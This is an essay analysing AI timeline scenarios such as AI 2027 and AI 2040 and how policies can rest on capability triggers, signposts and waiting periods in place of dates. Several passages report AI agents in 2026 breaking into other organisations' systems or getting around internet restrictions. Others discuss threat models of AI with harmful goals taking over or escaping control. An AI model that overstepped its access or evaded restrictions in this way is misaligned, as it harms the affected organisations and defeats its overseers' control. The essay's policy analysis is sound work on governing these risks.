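| New president takes office | January 2029 | January 2029 | January 2029 |

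In the original, the president has 13 months left in office when superintelligence arrives. If the whole story moves a year later, the committee votes a few weeks before an election, and superintelligence arrives while a president-elect is waiting to take office. If the story stretches instead, SAR arrives in the month of the election, and the committee votes a few weeks after the inauguration, when many senior posts may still be empty.

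A different government could change the plot. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals lobby for rules to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support. A new president might have other allies, or might have won by promising to rein in the AI companies. The author would have to work out the vote again.

A small difference in pace can change who is president when superintelligence arrives. It arrives before the inauguration only if the pace ratio is above about 0.7. At 0.75, the figure Kokotajlo used in August 2026, it arrives at about the time of the election. An author could avoid the problem by moving the whole story by exactly four years, but has no other reason to choose four.

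### Fixed dates and fixed durations

Budgets cause a similar problem. The American government's financial year starts on 1 October. In the original story, officials alarmed by the superhuman coder in March 2027 have to wait until October for the next regular budget, two months after SAR arrives. In the stretched version, the coder arrives in March 2028, the budget takes effect in October and SAR follows in November. If Congress passes the budget on time, the government could pay for inspectors or secure data centres before SAR arrives, and a stretched plot in which the government does nothing with the money would be hard to believe.

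Other events have no fixed date but take a fixed amount of time. *AI 2027* allows 150 days for a very large training run in OpenBrain's new data centres. Stretching the story to run at 0.65 of its original pace would turn this into 231 days, even though slower AI research doesn't slow down the chips.

Power plants and data centres are also built on their own timetables. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* found that most of the 103 recommendations in the White House's July 2025 plan had made progress, but that work on energy and infrastructure was still under way. Construction that has already started will mostly continue even if AI models disappoint for a year. The February grading found this kind of mismatch, with computing power mostly on pace and capabilities behind.

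A company that reaches a milestone late may have more computing power than it had in the story. If its supply grows threefold a year and the superhuman coder arrives a year late, the company can run about three times as many copies of it. The takeoff could then go faster than in the story, whereas stretching the timeline makes it slower. If the coder arrives early, the company has fewer chips than in the story and may have to choose between running copies and training the next model.

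If the work of making AI safe goes more slowly than a scenario assumes, a treaty that protects that work has to last longer and is more likely to fail before the work is done. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander points out that the START and New START arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The agreement in *AI 2040* has to last from 2029 to 2040. A reply in the discussion under thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, drawing on the team's modelling, gives about a 50% chance that the agreement collapses or badly weakens by then. If that risk is the same every year and the safety work runs at 65% of the planned speed, the agreement would have to last 17 years instead of 11, and its chance of surviving would fall from 50% to about 34%.

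### Rewriting the story

Rewriting the scenario lets the author work through these consequences. Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, did this in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which starts again from the first half of 2026 and reaches takeoff about five years later than the original. In his ending, Chinese leaders control a superintelligence that gives them a decisive advantage over every other country. This happens in neither ending of *AI 2027*, so adding five years to its dates would not have produced it. The delay may not be the only reason for the difference, since Dean was writing alone and had his own views, but a later takeoff gives China more time to catch up.

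Writing a new scenario can take so long that its dates also become outdated. *AI 2027* took 15 months from first draft to publication, and *AI 2040* took most of the group's time for a year.

### Why *AI 2027* kept its year

When Kokotajlo's median forecast moved to 2028, the team kept the story in 2027, partly to avoid the extra work. Kokotajlo has also said that a one-year delay would not really have affected the story's implications, and that the team would have rewritten it if they had concluded from their timelines model that 2027 was implausible.

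That is a good defence of the chapters about AI research and the race with China, which would read much the same if they were set in 2028. It is a weaker defence of the politics, because moving the events one year later puts the crucial vote just before an election. Readers of the later version would have learned something different about how an American government might handle the crisis.

The team disclosed the change. A footnote in the scenario mentioned the later median, and the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make so much of the difference.

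The authors didn't change the dates in the story after publication. They added a note about modes and medians to the foreword in November 2025 and published new forecasts every few months during 2026. Because the original dates are still there, anyone can grade them, which would be impossible if the authors kept correcting them. A newcomer who reads only the scenario, though, gets forecasts from early 2025, with a warning at the front.

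Leaving the dates alone also saved the team from correcting them twice. If they had moved the story to Kokotajlo's January 2026 median of December 2030, they would have wanted to move most of it back by November, when they announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027. This was partly luck, since they could not have known it in January.

### *AI 2040* and the missing years

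In *AI 2040*, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. By 10 November 2026, four months after publication, the authors expected SAR, roughly the same milestone, in 2027. That left about three years less to carry out their plan.

In Hamamoto's schedule, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it changes little. In 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes an end to the race and China agrees. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare their big purchases and sales, each country inspects the other's facilities, and all new training runs stop. By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

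The deal also depends on devices that show what a data centre is being used for without revealing everything else. Alexander estimated in July 2026 that these would take one to two years to get ready. The table works backwards from two possible dates for SAR, assuming that each step has to be complete by the time SAR arrives.

| Step in the plan | Time needed | If SAR arrives at the end of June 2027 | If SAR arrives at the end of December 2027 |
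|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that monitor data centres | One to two years | Start between July 2025 and July 2026 | Start between January 2026 and January 2027 |
| Declaring, tracing and inspecting chips | About a year | Start by July 2026 | Start by January 2027 |
| A new president, elected on AI | Fixed: January 2029 | 19 months too late | 13 months too late |

In the timetable of *AI 2040*, a two-year programme to build the devices that began in January 2027 would finish just as the negotiations opened. To finish in time for the earlier arrival date, the programme would have had to begin a year before *AI 2040* was published. It could still finish in time for the later date, but only if the devices take little more than a year to build and the chip declarations start almost immediately.

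These deadlines are slightly too strict, because SAR falls short of superintelligence and an agreement reached a few months after it might still prevent the worst outcomes. But Hamamoto reports that Lifland's median estimate of the time from the automated coder to AI that could take over is only about a year in an unrestrained race, so the extra time is only months.

*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that people who worry about AI should use the time up to the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates, because every candidate will claim to be cautious in the general election. This advice depends on much of the danger falling in the 2029–2033 presidential term, a claim for which the paper cites *AI 2040*. If SAR arrives in 2027, it will come before the first primary vote, and nobody can bring the election forward.

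Until January 2029, the current president can veto any bill Congress passes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November 2026 elections. The party is four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more than the Democrats have in the Senate and up to 40 more than they have in the House. Wiblin thinks enough Republicans might support an AI bill to reach 60 votes, but that a strong bill would struggle to survive a veto. He expects more from narrower measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones.

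Little of the preparation existed by autumn 2026. According to the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026), the main federal commitment was a 308-word voluntary agreement, and the White House had not explained how to carry it out. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the AP that companies now measured the time between model generations in weeks.

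Written proposals for monitoring were more developed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how states could check, for example, that developers wait for an assessment of the risks to international security before deploying powerful models widely. It also lists the remaining research problems. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues warned that their preferred way of slowing the riskiest research would be impossible without immediate preparation. They chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research never became dangerous, and they were unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm.

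Some steps need much less time. Companies can stop a training run in days, and governments already know where the largest data centres are because they are hard to hide. In November Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. In *AI 2040* the pause comes after China has agreed to a deal, and inspections begin in the same year. A pause without that agreement could start much sooner, but American companies would have to accept it without knowing whether Chinese companies were pausing too.

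Faster progress could also weaken the case for the plan. Lifland estimated, without much confidence, that the plan had a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with harmful goals, compared with 25% for an unrestrained race. Both figures assume that the United States adopts its plan in early 2029. If SAR arrives in 2027 and nobody slows down, a race could be over before the plan is adopted, and the 72% estimate would no longer apply.

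AI Futures Project can fairly answer that it never relied on 2030. The scenario's website says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and that the team wants something like its plan soon because it doesn't know how much time is left. In August the team also published tentative proposals for American regulation that wouldn't need China's agreement. The missed date therefore makes the recommendation to act quickly more urgent. But it invalidates the story's explanation of how a reluctant government comes to act, which relies on two years of mounting alarm and an election.

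### Headlines about a postponed apocalypse

When forecasts move later, the public may conclude that the danger has passed. After the team's December 2025 forecasts, news sites retold a Guardian article about Kokotajlo's change of view. Antena 3 in Romania ran the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), and tportal in Croatia ran *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?").

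The retellings also changed the dates. The full headline in Croatia's tportal said that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027. The article correctly put humanity's extinction in the middle of 2030, in one possible version of the story, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought the date was three years earlier. Romania's Antena 3 put the extinction in the middle of the 2030s, so its audience could have believed it came about five years later than in the original scenario.

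Both articles mentioned that 2027 had been the team's most likely year, and Antena 3 added that some members expected later dates. Both also quoted Kokotajlo's reply on X, which said that events seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it was published and had since lengthened a little. His reply is accurate, and calling 2027 the most likely year did not guarantee it. But the headline is the part most people see, and the title of *AI 2027* also contains the year.

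How much trust a forecaster should lose when a date misses depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose a reader thinks that the forecaster in the lognormal example, who gives AGI a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, is as likely to have the right model of AI as a sceptic who gives it 5%. If 2027 ends without AGI, which the forecaster thought 68% likely and the sceptic 95%, the reader should favour the sceptic by only 58% to 42%. A reader who mistook the forecaster's most likely year for a prediction made with 90% confidence would instead put the forecaster's chance of having the right model at about 10%, and so would lose too much trust in the forecaster.

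Some critics object to a scenario's claims about what AI can do and what would follow, so different dates would not have satisfied them. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development attacked *AI 2040* because they don't believe that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If SAR fails to arrive in 2027, Marcus will look better informed, but that result would also be consistent with a forecast that SAR arrives in 2029.

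Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, did object to the pace, telling the Guardian that the real world's enormous inertia will delay a complete change in society. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) cited the same inertia as a reason for business leaders not to relax. It took the February grading to mean that AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2032, but said institutions would need more than a decade to absorb the AI they already had, a figure for which it offered no calculation. Its advice is still sounder than the headlines about a postponed apocalypse, because a company that has to retrain its staff gains little from learning that AGI is two years further off.

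Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of *AI 2040*, advised the team to remove all the dates so that people would discuss the details instead of the year. thezvi disagreed, as he had when people made similar criticisms of *AI 2027*. He thinks that a story like this needs dates, that critics would have mocked a version without them, and that people who stop at the headline would never have engaged with the rest.

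He is right that removing the dates would remove the pacing and most of what anyone could check. His last point is less convincing, because Twyman read *AI 2027* and still took its date for a forecast. The team could also have kept every date in the text and left the year out of the title. Fewer people might then have noticed the scenario, which is a real drawback for authors who want to influence governments.

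### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of danger can prove wrong because people acted on it. The November post that predicted SAR in 2027 also urged companies to pause, and a long enough pause would keep SAR from arriving that year. Lifland and colleagues allowed for this by making their forecast conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

A forecast that assumes nobody slows down can differ a lot from an overall forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. So the forecaster can think SAR is likely in 2027 if nobody slows down, but still think it probably won't arrive that year. thezvi puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and notes that collective action would lengthen timelines, so part of his disagreement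 with the team may be about politics rather than technology.

The word "substantial" is harder to apply, as the pauses of 2026 show. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until the 28th. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September the Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported a broader, open-ended halt to training of OpenAI's most capable models.

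A two-week delay would hardly affect a grading. If SAR had been on course for August 2027, as in *AI 2027*, the delay would lower the pace ratio from 1 to 0.98, while a six-month delay would lower it to 0.82. The forecast doesn't specify how long a slowdown must last to be substantial, or whether one company's pause counts if its rivals carry on. If SAR fails to arrive, supporters could therefore blame almost any pause, and critics could dismiss them all as too short to matter.

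The 2026 pauses are also weak evidence that forecasts alter events. The companies acted after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems or got around restrictions, which would have worried them without any forecast. Scenarios may have made managers more likely to see such incidents as warnings, but that influence would be hard to separate from the shock of the incidents themselves.

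A scenario could also speed up the race it warns about. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. Antena 3 adds that Vance seemed to refer to it when he discussed the AI arms race with China. An official who reads that China is only months behind might support a negotiated slowdown, as the authors hope, or decide to go faster. The interview doesn't show which lesson Vance took from the scenario.

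Subtracting a pause from the final date only partly solves the scoring problem, because the pause may delay progress by less than its full length. Suppose companies stop training for six months and SAR arrives in February 2028, six months later than in *AI 2027*. Subtracting all six months gives a pace ratio of 1. But researchers would probably keep finding better algorithms during the pause, and new chips would keep arriving, so progress might be unusually fast afterwards. If the pause delayed SAR by only four months, SAR would otherwise have arrived in October 2027, and the ratio would be 0.93. A grader can avoid guessing the length of the delay by comparing events with the forecast only up to the day the pause began, as long as the forecaster has said in advance what should have happened by then.

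## Scenarios and plans that depend less on dates

A plan can depend on what AI is able to do instead of on a date. Suppose a government wants inspectors inside AI companies before AI can run their research without people. A law that starts inspections on 1 January 2029 is two years late if AI reaches that point at the start of 2027. If AI reaches it in 2035, the government pays for six years of inspections it may not have needed. A law that starts inspections once AI does half of a company's research avoids both problems, as long as somebody can tell when that happens and the inspectors arrive before AI does the rest.

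### If–then commitments

An if–then commitment names a capability and states what a company or government will do once an AI system has it. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, using the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help from it. People who expect the capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can agree to the same commitment because it contains no date.

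Several AI companies publish thresholds of this kind. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for hacking is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended systems. It needs suitable tools and access, but it doesn't need a human to direct every stage. In August 2026 the company thought its Astra model might have reached that level. It gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations and announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

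Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests that are easy to repeat, then slower investigations, such as having experts probe the model. An internal advisory group weighs the results, and the company's leaders decide. No single test score determines their decision, and they have to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as good.

The company that makes this judgement also pays for the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. She also reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after Astra neared the threshold. The new rules may well be stricter, but outsiders can't rely on a published commitment to predict what a company will do if the company can change it as the threshold gets close. CFG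 considered making this situation one of its main parameters, describing it as a leading company crossing its own threshold without safeguards in place. It was very uncertain whether the company would find a way to carry on.

A commitment is weaker still if outsiders can't check its condition. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop developing AI if it came to believe that doing so safely was impossible, but outsiders can't observe what the company believes.

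Scenario writers can also count months from a milestone instead of giving dates. *AI 2027* would then put the superhuman coder in month 0, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in month 5, the committee's vote in month 7 and superintelligence in month 9. This version can't be wrong about when the superhuman coder arrives, but it keeps the original pacing after that, which could be just as wrong as the original date.

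### The same trigger at three speeds

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the later scenario by Romeo Dean, shows how much pacing matters after a milestone by splitting into two branches when AI automates coding. In the fast branch, AI helps invent "brain-like" algorithms that need about a thousandth of the data. In the slow branch, AI systems learn on the job, so progress depends on how widely companies and governments deploy them. Dean's summary puts the superhuman coder in 2032, but the story has it in January 2033.

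The table takes a government response that begins when the superhuman coder arrives and needs six months to complete.

| Scenario | Superhuman coder | SAR | Superintelligence | Situation when the response is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 | One month after SAR |
| Dean's fast branch | January 2033 | February or March 2033 | By the end of summer 2033 | The company is starting to train its superintelligence |
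| Dean's slow branch | January 2033 | Late 2034 | 2035 | SAR is still more than a year away |

In Dean's fast branch, a government has almost six more years than in *AI 2027* to prepare for the superhuman coder, but less time to react once it arrives. A later forecast for the first milestone therefore doesn't show that a government can safely respond more slowly.

In the fast branch, an American company leads and loses control of its AI, while in the slow branch China wins and stays in control. Dean says he doesn't consider China inherently more likely to prevent an AI takeover, and attributes the different outcomes to circumstances that tend to accompany each speed. With only these two branches, readers can't tell how the fast takeoff would have gone under Chinese leadership. Dean wrote this rough scenario on three Sundays and has since decided that China's progress in chipmaking would probably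 be slower than he depicted.

### One policy in several futures

CFG's five futures, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, can show how the same policy would fare at different speeds of progress. One example is a ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would prevent outsiders from downloading the model and running it themselves.

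In the "bright winter" ending of "Plateau", models that anyone can download keep AI cheap and widely available, and large companies have good defences against cybercrime. Banning these models would deprive the public of large benefits and prevent little harm. In the other ending, researchers remove the safeguards from a published model in December 2027, and criminals use the uncensored versions for automated hacking. The United States, the European Union and China ban such models in the first half of 2028, but nobody can recall the copies already online. In "Big AI", the American government moves towards restricting open models in 2027 because of alarm over deepfakes, while a few companies take control of the market.

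The ban is therefore useful in one of these futures if it comes before December 2027. In the others, it could raise prices or strengthen dominant companies. Better cyber defence for small businesses and local governments would help in all of them, so a government can start on it without knowing which future is coming, but it needs some way to find that out before deciding on the ban.

Having several scenarios doesn't by itself make a plan depend less on dates. Readers can pick the scenario that suits a policy they already favour, and every set of scenarios leaves something out. CFG's "Loss of Control" ending, for instance, finishes in 2032, before the superhuman coder arrives in Dean's scenario.

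### Signposts and how much to learn from them

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that is more likely in one scenario than in another. An author who uses one estimates how likely the observation is in each scenario.

Suppose a reader thinks a fast and a slow scenario are equally likely. A signpost has a 0.6 chance of appearing by the end of next year in the fast scenario and a 0.2 chance in the slow one. If it appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the fast scenario:

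(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%

The slow scenario falls to 25%. If the signpost doesn't appear, the likelihoods are 0.4 under the fast scenario and 0.8 under the slow one, and the fast scenario falls to 33%. A reader who started at 10% for the fast scenario would move to 25% on seeing the signpost, so two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the likelihoods, which here is three to one. A second signpost with the same ratio would raise the probability from 75% to 90%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two productivity surveys at the same company could share a bias, in which case the second might add very little.

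Some famous predictions are poor signposts for telling fast scenarios from slow ones. Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late-2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when AI was probably already writing most of the company's code. AI could therefore write 90% of code in a slow scenario too. If the chance of this were 90% in a fast scenario and 80% in a slow one, seeing it happen would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 50% to only 53%.

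Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research looked for better signposts to test this prediction. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Redwood worked backwards from March 2027, mostly by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to about 60% of its length.

| Date | If powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
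|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, with two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, with tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |

Redwood Research expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March. It gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and said in advance that it would raise this to about 15% if the June row came true. That would multiply the odds by about 2.8, almost the same strength of evidence as in the worked example. The post also described how to update if progress fell between the two forecasts or was slower than both. This is useful because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed scenarios, so one of them will look most likely even if all of them are wrong.

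It was hard to tell whether AI had met the June signpost's threshold of a threefold speed-up. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of software engineers, while estimates in surveys of Anthropic's employees had reached fourfold. Redwood Research had foreseen that people might struggle to agree on the speed-up.

CFG's parameters also vary in how easy they are to check. Anyone can check whether a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations is available to download. It is much harder to check whether AI agents could make AI research three times as fast, since CFG counts the ability even if no company is using it. The people who need to act on a signpost must be able to see it, but some of the most informative signposts are visible only inside a company.

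### Adaptive pathways

Water planners have a method for deciding what to do after a signpost appears. In a 2013 paper on "dynamic adaptive policy pathways", Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed finding the conditions in which each policy would stop meeting its goals, and mapping which policies could replace it. Planners then keep the current policy until those conditions approach. London's plan for the Thames estuary is similar. Planners track indicators such as sea level and can bring work on flood defences forward or delay it.

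The replacement has to be ready before the old policy fails. Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and building a higher one takes 15 years. If the sea rises half a centimetre a year, it will rise 7.5 centimetres during construction, so work has to start by the time the rise reaches 42.5 centimetres. If it rises one centimetre a year, work has to start by 35 centimetres. The planners need to know how fast the sea is rising, but not the year in which the rise will reach 50 centimetres.

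AI capabilities tend to grow by doubling, which makes the point at which preparation must start much more sensitive to the speed of progress. Suppose a country's AI rules work until the METR task horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work, and new rules take a year to prepare.

| Time horizon doubles every | Doublings during the year of preparation | Time horizon when preparation has to start |
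|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 57 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 20 hours |
| 2 months | 6 | 2.5 hours |

Even a plan without dates needs a forecast of how fast AI will progress. By February 2026, the leading METR task horizon at 50% success was about 12 hours. If progress then sped up to a doubling every two months, the government would already be late in starting, but with a doubling every eight months it would still have more than a year before it had to start.

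Some AI plans already combine a date with a condition. In *AI 2040*, the countries that have paused AI development resume it in January 2030, once they are confident that their models are safe from theft. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) explains that the *AI 2040* plan doesn't depend on that month, because the countries could stay paused until they were confident. It does depend somewhat on the countries eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. Larsen also describes variants of a full halt that would end when researchers had made enough progress on alignment, built reliable lie detectors or found ways to enhance human intelligence.

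Anthropic used a smaller version of this approach in November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027, and will postpone it again if its security and safety work isn't good enough by then. The January date gives staff a target without committing the company to train an unsafe model, though Anthropic itself decides whether the work is good enough.

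Waiting for a condition can also change the risks of what comes next. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that *AI 2040* lets "dry tinder" build up, meaning computing power that the rules keep away from the most dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly redirect it to that research. Sea wall planning doesn't have this problem, because delaying a wall doesn't make the sea rise faster later.

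### Effects by degree of warming

Climate scientists often report effects by the amount of warming instead of by year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that the kind of extreme heat that occurred once a decade in the late 19th century would occur about four times a decade at 1.5°C of warming, between five and six times at 2°C and more than nine times at 4°C. The world might reach 2°C in the early 2040s with very high emissions, in the early 2050s with intermediate ones, or never. If an emissions forecast is wrong, the dates change, but the estimates for 2°C can still be used.

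An AI scenario could do the same by describing what happens to jobs or cybercrime once AI can complete tasks that take people a month. Readers who disagree about when this will happen could still discuss the consequences. The OECD working paper and the GO-Science scenarios come close, although both tie their capability levels to 2030.

The method works less well for effects that build up over time. Sea level keeps rising for centuries after temperatures stabilise, so "2°C" doesn't determine how high the sea will be. AI's effects also lag behind its capabilities. An introduction to the Kokotajlo interview by Rodriguez and Cox suggests that even if AI were frozen at today's capabilities, it would transform society about as much as the internet did, over 20 years. In *AI 2040* the pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top experts, and the number of AI systems continues to double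 once or twice a year. After five years without any gain in capability, there would be between 32 and about 1,000 times as many systems. A useful table of effects would need a row for each capability and columns for the number of years since it arrived.

### Unclear and late triggers

Climate scientists also have an agreed measure, global temperature. AI has no equivalent, as a proposal from OpenAI shows. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief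 scientist, published eight days earlier.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on other evaluations as well as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them on its own internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

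Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he disagrees with Amodei about how promising it is to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, and argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. But the limit would apply only to what companies put into research, so it would need adjusting as better algorithms got more out of the same chips.

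Even with a clear threshold, a warning can come late, because a company can fully test a model only after building it. OpenAI's finding about Astra could affect who got access and under what safeguards, but the model already existed. Infrequent tests add to the delay. If a capability doubles every four months and a regulator tests for it every six, a capability just below the threshold at one test could be about 2.8 times the threshold at the next. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as before release. That would catch some problems earlier, but an assessment at the start of training has to rely on predictions of what the model will be able to do.

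### Too little time to respond

A milestone is a useful trigger only if there is time to respond before the next one. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives four months after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so a government that needs a year to act has to start well before SAR.

Amodei proposes slowing the sequence by law. When a company develops a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version with a 14-day wait. During the wait, researchers could study the new model, and the company could use it for safety and security work.

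Lifland's estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, with wide uncertainty. The second column refers to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to AI that automates white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is small because the company's other research continues during the postponement, which happens only once. A 14-day waiting period can have a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model.

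Lifland assumes that the 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, assumptions he calls generous. Even then, five extra months would not be enough for a law that takes 18 months. The waiting period helps most if officials have already prepared a response and only have to put it into effect.

### Budgets and laws

Governments can prepare a response by passing a law that takes effect when a condition is met. In American unemployment insurance, for example, extra weeks of benefits become available in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level, so Congress didn't have to predict the next recession. The rule works because the government regularly publishes unemployment figures that both parties accept as a basis for payments. A law triggered by AI capabilities would need an agency to produce a similarly accepted measure, and companies might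 challenge the agency's findings in court.

Funding is harder to make conditional on a milestone. Legislatures usually approve spending for a particular year, and inspectors must be paid while they wait. If a standing team of trained inspectors cost $20 million a year, the government would spend $40 million if the milestone came in two years and $200 million if it came in ten. The finance ministry will want to know which is more likely, so budgeting still requires a forecast of dates. Election dates also don't move with the pace of AI development, as the stretched versions of *AI 2027* showed.

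One compromise is to combine a trigger with a latest date. A licensing law could take effect when an agency certifies that AI does half of a leading company's research, or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. The date protects the public if the agency misses the milestone or a company conceals it. If AI progresses slowly, companies will face licensing before it is needed, unless the legislature reviews the date beforehand. Choosing the date still requires a forecast, but a two-year error does less damage than in a law that relies on the date alone.
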